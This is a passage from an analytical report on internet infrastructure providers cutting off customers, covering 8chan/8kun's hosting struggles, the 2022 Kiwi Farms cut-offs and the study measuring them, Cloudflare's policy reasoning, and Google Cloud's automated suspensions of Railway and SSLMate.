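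Some evidence supports Watkins's account of the disputed 71 days. The site came back without /pol/, the politics board where the gunmen had posted, and administrators now had to approve each board. But by his own account, he was already working on emergency restrictions when the El Paso attack happened, and he had not taken the site down to do it. On 5 September his lawyer told The Verge that the owners hoped to have the site back in about a week, but it stayed down longer than that.

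Brennan was working against them all this time. He looked for the providers where the new site was being tested, emailed each one and explained on Twitter how others could add to the pressure. He told CBS News that he had delayed the relaunch by more than a month. If so, at least two weeks of the disputed period were also due to the operators, and Watkins chose to keep the site offline for no more than 57 days. But Brennan had good reason to overrate his campaign, and nobody outside the company can check the figure.

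The October attempts are better documented. Watkins planned to relaunch the site as 8kun on 17 October, using the British provider Zare. The Daily Dot reported that Zare withdrew less than a day after Ron Watkins announced that the data transfer was about to start. A Zare spokesman told VICE News that the company had never dealt with anyone called Jim Watkins and that he assumed the sign-up details were fake. Watkins then turned to the Chinese companies Tencent and Alibaba, and Alibaba dropped him within days.

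8kun finally appeared on Saturday 2 November, on the network of the Russian company Selectel, which blocked it the same day. VDSina, another Russian provider that carried the site, at first told complainants to contact Russia's internet regulator, but cut the site off after a CBS reporter got in touch on Monday morning. 8kun was online again about an hour later, according to CBS News' *8chan sputters back to life with new name*. CTV News' *Notorious forum website 8chan officially comes back online as '8kun'* (2019) also reported that it was online that Monday. Soon afterwards it was briefly online through Media Land, a Russian "bulletproof" host, which means that it sells its willingness to ignore complaints. The internet address 8kun used there was not validly allocated to anyone. The US, the UK and Australia imposed sanctions on Media Land in November 2025, Intel 471 reported.

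A copy on Tor, a network that hides where a site is hosted, was meant as a fallback but barely worked. The main site first returned after 89 days and stayed unreliable for weeks afterward. Prince correctly predicted that 8chan would survive, but he expected a brief interruption, and it lasted about three months.

### One host, many suppliers

Since its relaunch, 8kun has depended mainly on VanwaTech, a company Lim founded in 2019 after selling BitMitigate. The apparent aim was to build a delivery network that would stay online even if mainstream companies withdrew their services, as Macuk (2019) explained in *8chan back online under the name 8kun*. Lim shared Watkins's views on free speech and ignored requests to drop the site, so critics targeted the companies that connected VanwaTech to the internet and protected it.

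On Sunday 18 October 2020, Ron Guilmette, the researcher who would target Parler's addresses three months later, telephoned CNServers in Oregon. CNServers was filtering attacks on VanwaTech's addresses under a contract with an intermediary, Spartan Host. Its owner expressed shock, and the company withdrew within minutes, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2020). The Daily Beast reported that the outage lasted several hours. Spartan Host redirected the traffic through DDoS-Guard, the Russian-owned company that would soon carry Parler's static page. Spartan Host's founder said he would keep VanwaTech as a customer, but he had dropped it too by the following January, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021). DDoS-Guard dropped VanwaTech that month, after the Capitol riot and questions from a newspaper, and VanwaTech replaced it with an American company.

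The journalist Brian Krebs set off the next outage when he asked Psychz Networks, a hosting provider in Los Angeles, whether it knew that it was 8kun's only link to the internet. He asked on Sunday 10 July 2022, and Psychz removed VanwaTech that Tuesday, while a congressional committee was showing video testimony from Watkins. Watkins suspected that the two events were connected. The site was back by Friday through a Russian provider, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2022).

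CNServers had not known whom it was serving, and Krebs guessed that Psychz had not either. VanwaTech was their customer, or their customer's customer. Guilmette argued that Spartan Host had used a confidential connection agreement to hide its part. Their tolerance periods were a few minutes and about two days from when somebody told them, but would be far longer if counted from the first day of service. Cloudflare could not have pleaded ignorance, because 8chan was its direct customer and Christchurch had been widely reported.

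Kiwi Farms joined 8kun on VanwaTech in September 2022. One Friday that month, VICE found 8kun offline and Kiwi Farms loading very slowly. Watkins still owns 8kun, which was running in 2026. Brennan died in January 2026.

### How many users came back?

No published count of posts or visitors seems to cover both 8chan and 8kun. The best substitute is Squire's comparison of their ranks on two lists of the million most popular domains. Alexa's list relied largely on data from people who had installed its browser extension. Cisco's Umbrella list ranks domains by how many users of Cisco's lookup service request them.

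8chan reached its highest Alexa rank, 886th, two days after the Christchurch attack. From 2020 onwards, its successor 8kun never came near 8chan's rankings. It was outside the top million on many days, and on most days in the year after the Capitol riot. 8kun also failed to recover 8chan's position on the Umbrella list, but that list needs more careful interpretation because it counts lookups whether or not a page loads. 8chan averaged about 77,000th there on 5 to 7 August 2019, slightly better than in the days after Christchurch, although it was offline for nearly all of those three days. That figure therefore measures people trying to see a site that was in the news.

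Both lists point to a large and lasting decline, but neither can measure its size, because a rank depends on how other sites are doing and neither list counts visits through Tor. An earlier episode suggests that the way the site moved affected how many visitors it lost. In January 2015 a registrar cancelled 8chan's domain over child sexual abuse images, but Brennan persuaded it to let the old address forward visitors to a new one, and the site regained its old ranking in less than a month. In 2019 visitors to the old address found nothing for three months and then had to learn a new name.

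8kun also differed from 8chan. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, studied 8kun over its first year and found users complaining about technical faults, missing boards and the need for permission to open new ones. Some had moved to Discord and Telegram. Others disliked the site's association with the QAnon conspiracy theory, which they regarded as an obsession of older people. CREST warned that 8chan's and 8kun's user bases are difficult to compare accurately. Watkins's changes therefore caused some of 8kun's losses, and the rankings don't show how much was due to them and how much to the cut-off.

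## What happened when many providers dropped Kiwi Farms?

In the last four months of 2022, at least eleven organisations withdrew a service from the harassment forum Kiwi Farms or blocked traffic to it. Researchers had been copying the forum's public posts for years, so its losses can be measured much better than those of Parler or 8chan.

Joshua Moon, a former 8chan administrator, launched Kiwi Farms in 2013. Its users collect personal information about people they mock, many of them transgender, disabled or autistic, and some users harass those people offline. At least three people have killed themselves after such harassment.

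Companies had been dropping the forum for years. Vu and colleagues list Google's advertising service, Mastercard, Visa and PayPal in 2016, hundreds of small server-rental companies between 2014 and 2019, and the maker of its forum software in late 2021. None of this reduced the forum's overall activity. Its longest outage before 2022 lasted 19 days in early 2017, when Moon himself closed the forum because people were harassing his family.

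### Cloudflare's refusal and reversal

On 5 August 2022 someone falsely told police in London, Ontario, that Clara Sorrenti, a transgender activist who streams on Twitch as Keffals, had committed murders and was planning more. Using a false report to send armed police to a victim's home is known as swatting, and Vu and colleagues attribute this report to a Kiwi Farms member. Police held Sorrenti for more than ten hours and later cleared her. She moved to a hotel, which forum users identified from the bedsheets in a photograph of her cat.

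On 22 August Sorrenti started a Twitter campaign, #dropkiwifarms, to get Cloudflare to stop protecting the forum. The next day, a large DDoS attack cut posting on the forum by about 35%, but posting recovered within a day. A few days later, internet providers blackholed the forum and silenced it for two days. Cloudflare kept protecting the forum from attacks and withdrew only the feature for custom error pages, which it classed as hosting and therefore subject to stricter content rules.

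Cloudflare explained its position on 31 August without naming the forum. In *Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, Prince and Starzak wrote that ending security services because of what a customer publishes was the wrong policy. They added that dropping the Daily Stormer and 8chan did not mean Cloudflare had been right to do so, or that it would "ever do it again."

Three days later, on 3 September, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms. It wrote that specific threats on the forum had escalated over the previous 48 hours into an immediate danger to human life. It had been reporting possible crimes to police in several countries for two weeks, but the police were moving more slowly than the danger was growing. Cloudflare called the decision "dangerous", warned against treating it as a precedent and said that the policy of 31 August still applied.

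The Associated Press (2022) reported Cloudflare's decision as an about-face that followed Sorrenti's campaign. Cloudflare denied that it had acted "directly" because of the campaign. But it also said that forum users had felt attacked and become more aggressive as the campaign grew, so by its own account the campaign helped cause the emergency. Its statement did not describe the threats, so outsiders can't judge how much worse they were than what the forum had tolerated before.

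Cloudflare acted against Kiwi Farms 12 days after the campaign began and 29 days after the swatting, but it had probably tolerated the forum for much longer. The forum had been its customer for years, and in June 2021 the suicide of a software developer whom forum users had harassed made international news. If Cloudflare knew of the problem from then on, it tolerated the forum for more than 14 months.

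Moon seems to have had no useful notice. Initial Charge's *Cloudflare Blocks Kiwi Farms* (2022) quotes a statement, apparently his, that Cloudflare had discussed nothing with him and had sent only a vague suspension message. The post also describes it as unclear whether the block was permanent, since Cloudflare had not said it was.

### From Cloudflare to the Tier 1 networks

The forum was back the next day, at least intermittently, at a Russian address with protection from DDoS-Guard. Vu and colleagues reconstruct what followed from companies' statements, news reports and the operators' own announcements:

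| Date in 2022 | Who acted | What happened to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Cloudflare | Activity fell by about 20% |
| 5 September | DDoS-Guard | The Russian address went down and activity fell much further |
| 6 September | hCaptcha, which tells people from bots, and the Internet Archive | The forum lost a defence against bots and its public archive |
| 15 September | DiamWall, its next protection company, and the provider of its .top domain | By 18 September every address had failed, and the forum stayed silent until the 27th |
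| 23 October | Zayo, with other networks blocking intermittently from that day | The forum was silent for another week, until 30 October |
| 22 December | Internet providers | Blackholing cut activity by 70% for a short time |

From 23 October, the networks that rejected or discarded Kiwi Farms traffic included four Tier 1 providers: Zayo, Lumen, Arelion and GTT. Voxility, which in 2019 had cut off the company that stepped in to serve 8chan, did the same.

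Kiwi Farms was completely offline for about 15 days after Cloudflare's decision, compared with 35 for Parler and 89 for 8chan. But its second and more lasting return came 57 days after that decision, and for much of that time users had to find out which address still worked. Traffic moved from the main .net address to .ru, then to .top, .cc, .is and .st, as one after another failed. The operators posted 107 announcements on Telegram, a messaging service, mostly to tell users where the forum was and when it would be back.

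### How the study measured the damage

Vu and colleagues had a complete copy of Kiwi Farms' public posts from January 2013 to the end of 2022, a total of 10.1 million posts by about 59,000 users in about 48,000 threads. They added 525,000 messages from the forum's Telegram channels and 11,076 campaign tweets from 3,886 accounts. They also collected 4.6 million posts from Lolcow Farm, the forum's largest competitor, to find out whether users had moved there.

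The researchers took visit estimates from Similarweb, a company that combines data from internet providers, browser add-ons and other sources. They compared six months of Similarweb's figures with more than 19 million traffic records from their own servers. Similarweb counted too few visits but tracked rises and falls well, with a correlation of 0.83, so its estimates are better evidence of changes in traffic than of the number of visits. The estimates also include some failed attempts to reach the forum, since Similarweb reported visits to the main address while it was down.

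The researchers then split the second half of 2022 at 3 September and compared the days before with the days after. They used the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the days by a measure such as the number of posts and checks whether one group ranks lower than chance would explain. A few extreme days have little effect on the result because the test uses only their ranks. For posts, threads and users, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was below 1 in 10,000.

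They measured the effect with Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 (every later day is lower than every earlier one) to 1 (every later day is higher). For posts it was −0.89, which means that if someone picked one day from each period at random, the later day would have fewer posts about 95 times in 100. Leaving out the two silent weeks would lower that only to about 94. Cliff's delta shows how consistently activity was lower, but it doesn't measure how many posts the forum lost.

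A before-and-after test can't separate the effect of Cloudflare's decision from the effects of other events after 3 September. In mid-September, for instance, an attacker broke into the forum and its operators made all members reset their passwords, so some people may have stayed away for fear of exposure. Posting on Lolcow Farm, a similar forum, did not change significantly. This is some evidence against a general decline in such forums, and it also suggests that few Kiwi Farms users moved there.

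### What the forum lost

By the end of 2022, posts, threads and traffic had fallen to about half their earlier level. The study also reports that the number of active users roughly halved, although in one place it puts the fall at around 30%. The remaining users posted almost as often as before (the most active went from about 3.5 posts a day to 3), so most of the decline came from people leaving.

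Kiwi Farms lost a much larger share of its casual users than of its core users. Vu and colleagues defined core users as the most active 9% of members, who had written about 80% of all posts before the cut-off. Around half of the core users posted again after 3 September, compared with about 13% of the casual users, who made up the other 91% of members.

The 87% figure overstates how many casual users the cut-offs drove out, a caveat the study does not give. The study's 57,589 earlier users include everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have left long before Cloudflare acted. The figure for core users has the same problem. The fall in daily activity is better evidence because it is measured against the forum's activity a few weeks earlier.

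Some of the missing activity had moved to the forum's Telegram channels, which users turned to whenever the forum was down. On some days in October and November, the forum and Telegram together carried more messages than the forum alone had before the campaign. Most users went back to the forum once it was working again, and Telegram activity gradually declined.

Cloudflare's decision also drew attention to the forum, an example of what researchers call the Streisand effect, in which trying to suppress something publicizes it. Worldwide searches for the forum rose sevenfold, and visits to its addresses rose by at least half for a few days. Nearly 1,500 apparently new users posted after the cut-off. Software that rates the tone of text scored their posts as about 2 to 2.5 times as toxic as usual for their first two weeks, but their scores then fell towards those of older members.

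The campaign faded much sooner than the forum did. Tweets with the hashtag peaked at nearly 900 on 25 August, fell below 100 a day around the time Cloudflare and DDoS-Guard acted, and almost stopped two weeks later. Sorrenti tweeted that Kiwi Farms was dead and that she was moving on to her next campaign. Tweets did not surge again when the forum disappeared completely in September, and by the time the Tier 1 networks blocked it in October, hardly anyone had used the hashtag for about a month. Since the researchers counted only tweets with the hashtag, they would have missed anyone who kept complaining to networks directly.

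### Was half a success?

Vu and colleagues judge the campaign by the aim in its slogan, to "drop" Kiwi Farms. They conclude that it clearly failed because the forum came back. They concede that halving the forum might count as success if the aim was only to hurt it.

The campaigners' case is stronger than that concession suggests. Sorrenti's immediate problem was that a large crowd was looking for her. To identify a hotel from its bedsheets, someone has to recognise the sheets, and a smaller crowd is less likely to include that person. Casual users also give the most committed ones an audience. If the forum had half as many posts and visitors, its targets could reasonably expect fewer people to pass on their addresses, even if the site stayed online.

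But about half of the most active members remained, and a few determined people are enough for a swatting. Members may also have turned their attention to whoever had attacked the forum. The study can't settle whether harm fell, because it contains no data on offline harassment. The researchers did not look for police reports or complaints from victims, and they leave the link between the forum's activity and physical harassment to future work. The number of posts halved, but harm could have fallen by much more or much less.

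### Why the later steps hurt more

Cloudflare was by far the best-known company to drop Kiwi Farms, but its withdrawal reduced the forum's activity by only about a fifth. The forum had a Russian domain ready, which someone had registered in July 2021, the month the registrar DreamHost stopped serving the forum. DDoS-Guard was already willing to protect that domain. The servers and data were untouched, so users who learned the new address found the same forum.

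DDoS-Guard, which had replaced Cloudflare, left two days later. DiamWall, a smaller and less familiar company, took over, and after it left the operators had no outside protection they could rely on. If DDoS-Guard and DiamWall had refused the forum first, Cloudflare's withdrawal would probably have been the one that took it offline.

Protection companies also hide the addresses of their customers' servers. Once a server's address is known, attackers can flood it directly, and critics can look up which companies host it and connect it to the internet. The forum's Tor copy, which should have survived the loss of any domain name, also failed in September. Vu and colleagues presume that somebody had located the forum's servers.

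The few Tier 1 networks were harder to replace than any protection company. A forum can switch to another protection company in an afternoon, but it usually has no contract with a Tier 1 network and cannot choose which networks its visitors' traffic crosses. But Zayo's block kept the forum offline for only a week, because the operators found routes through other providers. All the networks would have had to block the forum continuously to keep it offline, and they blocked it only intermittently.

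Moon responded by doing more of the work himself. The operators built a filter that makes each visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can load a page. A person barely notices the delay, but an attacker who sends thousands of requests needs enough computing power to solve thousands of puzzles. They also moved the forum from VanwaTech, the host that served 8kun, to 1776 Solutions, a company Moon had founded.

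Once the forum ran its own host, no outside hosting provider could drop it in response to complaints. It still needed other companies for its domain names and internet connections, and the blackholing of 22 December cut its activity by 70% without any action by a host. Running its own host therefore moved the pressure to the networks, where a cut-off is more difficult to arrange but leaves the forum with fewer ways around it.

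### Should infrastructure companies judge content?

Carpenter (2022), in *Cloudflare didn't want cybersecurity companies silencing speech*, noted that arguments about deplatforming had mostly concerned social networks and hosts. The dispute over Kiwi Farms extended those arguments to companies that store none of the content.

Prince and Starzak gave the fullest case against intervening. They compared ending protection over offensive content to a fire department ignoring fires in the homes of people with bad morals, and to a telephone company cutting off racist callers. They also wrote that after Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer and 8chan, the number of authoritarian governments asking it to drop human rights organisations rose sharply, and that these governments often quoted its own explanations. They gave no figures, but it is plausible that the decisions encouraged such requests, since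 a company that says it never judges content can refuse them more easily than one that sometimes does.

The fire department comparison is weaker because putting out a fire protects the neighbours as well as the owner, whereas protecting Kiwi Farms helped its users keep finding and threatening people through the site. Cloudflare also didn't serve everyone. It already refused customers under sanctions and ended services for material that is illegal in the United States, such as child sexual abuse images. Its actual position was that legislators and courts should decide which content loses protection. That position didn't cover cases where police were too slow, and in September Cloudflare complained that no mechanism existed for such emergencies.

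Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* reports that Cloudflare had warned after both earlier cut-offs that the resulting pressure would probably fall hardest on marginalised groups. Here, transgender people, one of the groups Cloudflare had in mind, were asking for the cut-off. This does not refute the warning, which concerned later cases, but it shows that refusing to act also has victims. In 2024 Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and online crime, criticised the August 2022 policy on different grounds, pointing out that many sites selling bulletproof hosting used Cloudflare's nameservers, the machines that answer DNS queries. Free speech is a poor defence against that complaint, which concerns services for criminals rather than offensive opinions.

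DDoS-Guard and DiamWall agreed with Cloudflare that moderating customers' content was not their job. DiamWall added that giving in to public pressure was bad policy, but still dropped the forum because its content was "revolting". All three protection companies made an exception to their own rule against judging content within two weeks. Moon could hardly have predicted from their policies when each would drop the forum.

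EFF objected most strongly to action by networks. In August 2023, it complained about Hurricane Electric's action against Kiwi Farms. EFF did not defend the forum, and it wanted police and courts to pursue the harassers, but it objected to a network so far removed from the site deciding what people could reach. It argued that the site has no way to appeal and that companies in between suffer although they have done nothing wrong. It also argued that if networks accept this role for a hated forum, governments and other campaigners will ask them to do it again.

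Some of those harms occurred in 2022, when Cloudflare's action accidentally took down the site of a neo-Nazi group in New Zealand that used the same host as Kiwi Farms. A harmless customer could have lost its site in the same way. EFF's argument is also strongest where a cut-off is most effective. Kiwi Farms could replace Cloudflare within a day, so Cloudflare's decision did not stop other providers from serving the site. A Tier 1 network's decision is much harder to escape, so it needs more justification.

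The Greek company Harica, which issued the certificates that let browsers verify the forum's Tor address, tried a more formal procedure in May 2023. After a review, it announced that it would revoke the certificates because of harassment linked to suicides, and gave the forum three days to find another issuer. Its support staff then received threats, along with one polite message pointing out that only two companies in the world issued such certificates. Harica listened to this objection and postponed the decision the next day while it waited for police to investigate, so the forum kept its certificates for the time being.

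Vu and colleagues take a position between these camps. They regard dropping a customer as a contractual matter rather than a breach of free speech, and believe the harm from such forums may justify action. But European human rights law would require a state that wanted to close a forum to have a law that makes clear in advance what is illegal, and a neutral person to establish the facts. The closure would also have to be proportionate and necessary. They doubt that one member's crime could justify closing a whole community, and argue that a measure that does not work can hardly be necessary.

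### Maintainers and court orders

The study's main conclusion is that a series of court orders against individual providers is unlikely to work unless the authorities also stop the people who maintain the site, whether by arresting them, obtaining an order against them personally or deterring them in some other way.

In 2022 companies acted against Kiwi Farms on their own initiative, sometimes within days of one another, and the forum still returned. Vu and colleagues imagine Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, attempting the same through the High Court in London. It would obtain an order against one company, wait to see where the forum went, and return to court for the next order. Each round would take months instead of hours, while a capable operator needs only days to move. Moon, who ran Kiwi Farms, was capable enough to keep its software running after losing the licence, upgrade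 its hardware and build defences against attacks.

Arresting Moon was not an obvious option. He publicly denounced swatting and other crimes by forum users, and the researchers observe that skilled provocateurs stop just short of provoking a forceful police response. They contrast his case with that of Silk Road, an online drug market that closed after its founder was arrested.

No court ordered anyone to drop Kiwi Farms in 2022, so this part of the conclusion is inferred from how quickly the forum recovered after providers dropped it voluntarily. It also assumes that orders come one at a time. A court that could bind many providers at once would lose less time, though only within its own country. Arresting a site's maintainer can end the site, but its users may gather elsewhere. According to the study, the drug trade split among several smaller markets after Silk Road closed, and new forums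 succeeded Raid Forums after the FBI seized it.

### Kiwi Farms since 2022

The halving may not have lasted. Vu and colleagues mention that the forum suffered more attacks and interruptions after their data ended, and that at some point it was as active as before "the interruption". They do not make clear whether this means before September 2022 or only before one of the later outages. Between May and July 2023 the forum ran mainly on the dark web. In late July Moon tried to bring it back to the ordinary web at a Polish address, behind its own protection system, KiwiFlare, but that version was unstable at first.

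In May 2023, Liz Fong-Jones, a software engineer whom Kiwi Farms users had targeted, sued an Australian company, Flow Chemical, and its director for defamation, alleging that the company was helping to keep the forum online. Neither defended the case, and that October a court ordered them to pay her 445,000 Australian dollars plus costs. The judgment gave small suppliers a financial reason to avoid the forum, though a contested case might have gone differently.

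Ofcom eventually began demanding information from Kiwi Farms and 4chan, another message board, under the UK's Online Safety Act, which was not the approach Vu and colleagues had imagined. The companies behind the two sites sued Ofcom in a US federal court in August 2025. According to 404 Media's *4chan and Kiwi Farms Sue the UK Over Its Age Verification Law*, they argued that they had no operations in Britain and that British law did not apply to them.

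Judge Rudolph Contreras dismissed the suit on 15 September 2026 because US law generally protects foreign government agencies from lawsuits in US courts. *4chan, Kiwi Farms Lose U.S. Fight to Block UK Online Safety Act* (Curcio, 2026) reports that the judge did not decide whether Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment or whether the agency could collect its fines in the United States. Moon's company, Lolcow LLC, was still operating Kiwi Farms at the time, four years after Cloudflare blocked it.

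In October Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts stood in the way, Ofcom might have to accept that it could not recover some fines. In *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, Byrne (2026), a lawyer for the two sites, called this an admission of defeat, but Dawes was speaking only about collecting money. All the fines Curcio lists were against 4chan, and a fine would not take a forum offline.

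## How quickly do infrastructure operators act?

AWS and Cloudflare tolerated Parler, 8chan and Kiwi Farms for weeks, months or longer, then dropped each of them within days of a new event. The table also includes the Daily Stormer. Only AWS's complaints to Parler have exact dates. For 8chan and Kiwi Farms, the second column gives a widely reported event after which Cloudflare almost certainly knew about the problem.

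| Cut-off | First known complaint or warning | Triggering event | Decision | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare and the Daily Stormer | No date known | The site mocked Heather Heyer's death, then claimed that Cloudflare secretly supported it | 16 August 2017 | None reported |
| Cloudflare and 8chan | 15 March 2019, Christchurch shootings | 3 August 2019, El Paso shooting | 4 August 2019 | A few hours at most |
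| AWS and Parler | 17 November 2020, first two posts AWS reported | 6 January 2021, Capitol riot | 9 January 2021 | 28 to 36 hours |
| Cloudflare and Kiwi Farms | June 2021, a target's suicide made world news | Threats over the 48 hours before the decision | 3 September 2022 | No useful notice |

The tolerance periods were 53 days for Parler, 142 days for 8chan and more than 14 months for Kiwi Farms. In all three cases, the operator decided within three days of the triggering event. The Daily Stormer seems to fit this pattern. Prince wrote that his team had discussed for years how to treat such content, and he closed the account within days of the article about Heyer.

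### Why then and not earlier?

A death or a threat of one preceded all four decisions, but past deaths don't explain well when the operators acted. Cloudflare kept 8chan after the Christchurch gunman killed 51 people, then dropped it after an attack that killed fewer than half as many. The Daily Stormer had mocked a death, but nobody at Cloudflare accused it of causing one. When AWS dropped Parler and Cloudflare dropped Kiwi Farms, they gave more weight to violence they expected than to past deaths. An operator is easier to blame for a death it was warned about than for an earlier one.

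Press attention fits the dates better. Once reporters were asking about its role, Cloudflare publicly defended 8chan for less than a day. Its refusal to drop Kiwi Farms lasted three days (four, according to Techdirt's *Everyone's Mad At Cloudflare; Is There Room For Principled Takes On Moderation?*). In the famous cases, though, the attention and the violence arrived together, so nobody can separate their effects.

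Two small companies, CNServers and Psychz, are a better test. CNServers dropped 8kun's host within minutes of being asked about it, and Psychz did so in about two days. No new shooting had prompted either company, but someone was asking each by name why it served the site, as had happened to Cloudflare in August 2019. However, they had tolerated the site until then partly out of ignorance.

The last step went quickly because one executive could take it alone. Prince could drop the Daily Stormer without a hearing or a vote. But that power can't explain the date, because he also had it in March 2019 and did not use it.

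Cloudflare waited because it feared setting a precedent. In his 2019 post on 8chan, Prince pointed out that many Cloudflare customers run their own platforms on its network, so a strict policy at Cloudflare would override theirs. More than 19 million sites and services used the company at the time, and over half its revenue came from outside the United States. Any reason it gave for dropping one customer could be cited against another. In its posts on the Daily Stormer and Kiwi Farms, Cloudflare cited the legal saying that hard cases make bad law.

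Cloudflare tolerated Kiwi Farms for longer than 8chan, which suggests that each exception did not make the next one easier. In the post announcing the Kiwi Farms block, Cloudflare wrote that in both earlier cases it would have been appropriate to wait for legal process. Cloudflare's *Transparency Report H2 2025* counts no voluntary terminations in 2025, under a heading reserved for the "small number of well-publicized instances" in which it has taken this step. Cloudflare's reluctance looks real, but its record is stronger evidence of this than its explanations, because a company that merely wanted to avoid the work of judging its customers would also talk about precedent.

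### Suppliers following one another

Some operators acted after others had. According to Marzouk in *Cloudflare terminates service to Daily Stormer*, GoDaddy, Google and the software company Zoho had all acted against the Daily Stormer before Cloudflare did. Apple gave Parler its ultimatum the day before AWS sent its letter. Cloudflare had no other company to follow with 8chan, and it was the first protection company to drop Kiwi Farms, so imitation can't have started those two cases.

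The first provider's withdrawal helps explain why later ones acted faster. Cloudflare took months to drop 8chan and Kiwi Farms, while Voxility, DDoS-Guard and DiamWall tolerated one or the other for only hours or days. Each withdrawal sent the complaints, and often the attacks, to the next company, which was usually smaller. It also gave other companies a justification for leaving, as when several of Parler's vendors cited AWS's accusations.

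Networks that follow others in blocking a site can also reverse that decision. *Cutting a Hydra's Head* (Yen, 2025) traces the later history of Kiwi Farms through Moon's posts. Moon asked users who were customers of the networks blocking the forum to complain, and on 14 January 2023 he announced that no Tier 1 network was blackholing it any longer. If that is right, the block that Zayo began in October 2022 lasted at most 83 days. Moon had an incentive to declare victory, and networks had not given up the practice, since Hurricane Electric acted against the forum later in 2023. But the public campaign had been quiet for months by January, and many of the people still writing to the networks may have been the forum's own users.

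### The cases nobody hears about

The table's four episodes are all cases in which an operator cut off a customer and the press reported it. The table omits sites that an operator has tolerated for a decade and still serves, which would make the typical tolerance period longer, and customers that a provider quietly dropped after the first complaint, which would make it shorter. AWS acted against roughly 75 accounts over content in 2020, but nobody outside the company can say how long it waited before doing so.

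The triggering events are also somewhat uncertain. Reporters look for the cause of a cut-off in the days before it and usually find a plausible one, especially at a site where something ugly happens every week. Kiwi Farms is the clearest example, because Cloudflare said that threats had changed its mind but never described them.

The four cases therefore can't give an average response time. They show that a large operator may know of a problem for months without acting and then act overnight. In all four, a person thought about the decision, which many customers who lose service can't count on.

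### Railway, 19 May 2026

Railway takes developers' code, finds a machine for it, runs it and connects it to the internet. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users, with around 10 million services, programming interfaces and databases. Railway was paying Google Cloud about $2 million a month, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again, cuts off $2m/month customer without warning*.

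Railway had already tried to reduce its dependence on Google. After earlier trouble, it moved its customers' programs onto its own hardware, Railway Metal, finishing in March 2025. Demand then outgrew that hardware, and from the start of 2026 Railway rented extra machines from both AWS and Google. Its main database and its API, which programs use to give Railway instructions, had stayed on Google. The Stack quotes Railway as saying that leaving them there was "well within our risk model."

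The control system that told Railway where to route requests also ran on Google's servers. A request to a site hosted on Railway first reaches an edge proxy, a machine that looks up the program's location in a routing table and passes the request on. The proxies got this table from the control system, and each kept a temporary copy.

Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's account of the night almost minute by minute, in UTC:

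- 22:10: Monitoring detects that the API is failing, and a minute later the dashboard, where customers manage their programs, returns errors.
- 22:19: Engineers find that Google Cloud has suspended Railway's production account.
- 22:22: Railway files a top-priority ticket and contacts its account manager at Google.
- 22:29: Google restores access to the account, but every machine there has stopped and the disks are inaccessible.
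- 22:35: The proxies' copies of the routing table begin to expire.
- 23:54: All the disks are ready again.
- 01:38: The network is working and the proxies are passing on visitors' requests.
- 04:00: The API, dashboard and logins are all working.
- 06:14: Railway stops repairing and starts monitoring.
- 07:58: Railway declares the incident resolved.

The expiry at 22:35 extended the outage to customers who had nothing on Google. Their programs were still running on AWS or on Railway's own hardware, but the proxies could no longer locate them, so visitors got "not found" errors. At the worst point, nobody could reach any program Railway hosted, in any region.

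Recovery was slow because Google's reversal restored little beyond the account itself. Disks, machines and networking each needed separate repair, in that order. Railway then held back queued software updates to avoid overloading its systems. GitHub, where many of Railway's customers keep their code, began limiting Railway's requests because so many were arriving at once, which temporarily blocked some logins.

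Google Cloud's suspension of Railway must have begun by about 22:10, when the first failures occurred. Khanduri and De Arkland date it to 22:20, a minute after engineers had identified it as the cause. In *Google Cloud suspended major customer Railway.com without cause, causing outage* (Sharwood, 2026), Railway engineer Angelo Saraceno says the company noticed a problem at around 22:00. The suspension therefore lasted at least 19 minutes, rather than the nine that TechRadar counts from 22:20.

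Railway's figure of about eight hours for the outage is better supported. Counting to 06:14, the outage lasted 7 hours 54 minutes from the official start, or 8 hours 4 minutes from the first alarm. Counting until Railway closed the incident adds nearly two hours, though some sites were back after about three and a half hours. In an eight-hour outage, Google had the account suspended for roughly 4% of the time, and repairs took up the rest.

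Accounts of Google's response differ as well. Saraceno complained that Google's support team took an hour to engage, but the account was open again seven minutes after Railway filed its ticket. He may have meant help with the disks and the network, which Railway needed by then.

Nobody has fully explained the suspension. Railway calls it incorrect and says it was part of an automated action against many accounts, with no warning to individual customers. TechRadar, however, learned that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across a large number of accounts and had warned the affected users beforehand. A warning might have gone to an address that nobody at Railway was reading, but neither company has said so. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* states that nothing Railway did triggered the suspension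 and that Google has published no explanation, so the first claim rests on Railway's word. Railway runs code for millions of users, and one of them could have been mining cryptocurrency.

In both versions of events, no person at Google seems to have considered what suspending Railway's account would do. A human reviewer who saw a bill of $2 million a month would probably have called Railway first. InfoQ reports that, with the dashboard and API both down, Railway's customers couldn't retrieve their own database backups, and that one customer made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

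### Suspended three times

Railway could call an account manager, but small customers often have nobody to call. Andrew Ayer's company SSLMate manages the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It used Google Cloud mainly to connect to its customers' accounts there. In *Google Just Suspended My Company's Google Cloud Account for the Third Time* (2025), Ayer describes suspensions in 2024 and on two successive Fridays in autumn 2025. Google gave no notice of any of them and never told him why.

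The first time, support staff asked him to write from the account's email address, which the suspension had disabled, and to provide his projects' ID numbers, which he could see only by logging in. The third time, he appealed on a Friday and got an automated message on Sunday extending the suspension to everything. Google restored most of his projects on Monday, shortly after his blog post reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. One of his customers' connections kept working through all three suspensions, although it used the same suspended project as the others.

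Reversing the mistake took about three days for SSLMate and 19 minutes for Railway. Two cases don't establish a rule, but they suggest that a customer's size and any publicity it can attract affect how fast an operator reverses an automated mistake.

### UniSuper, 2024

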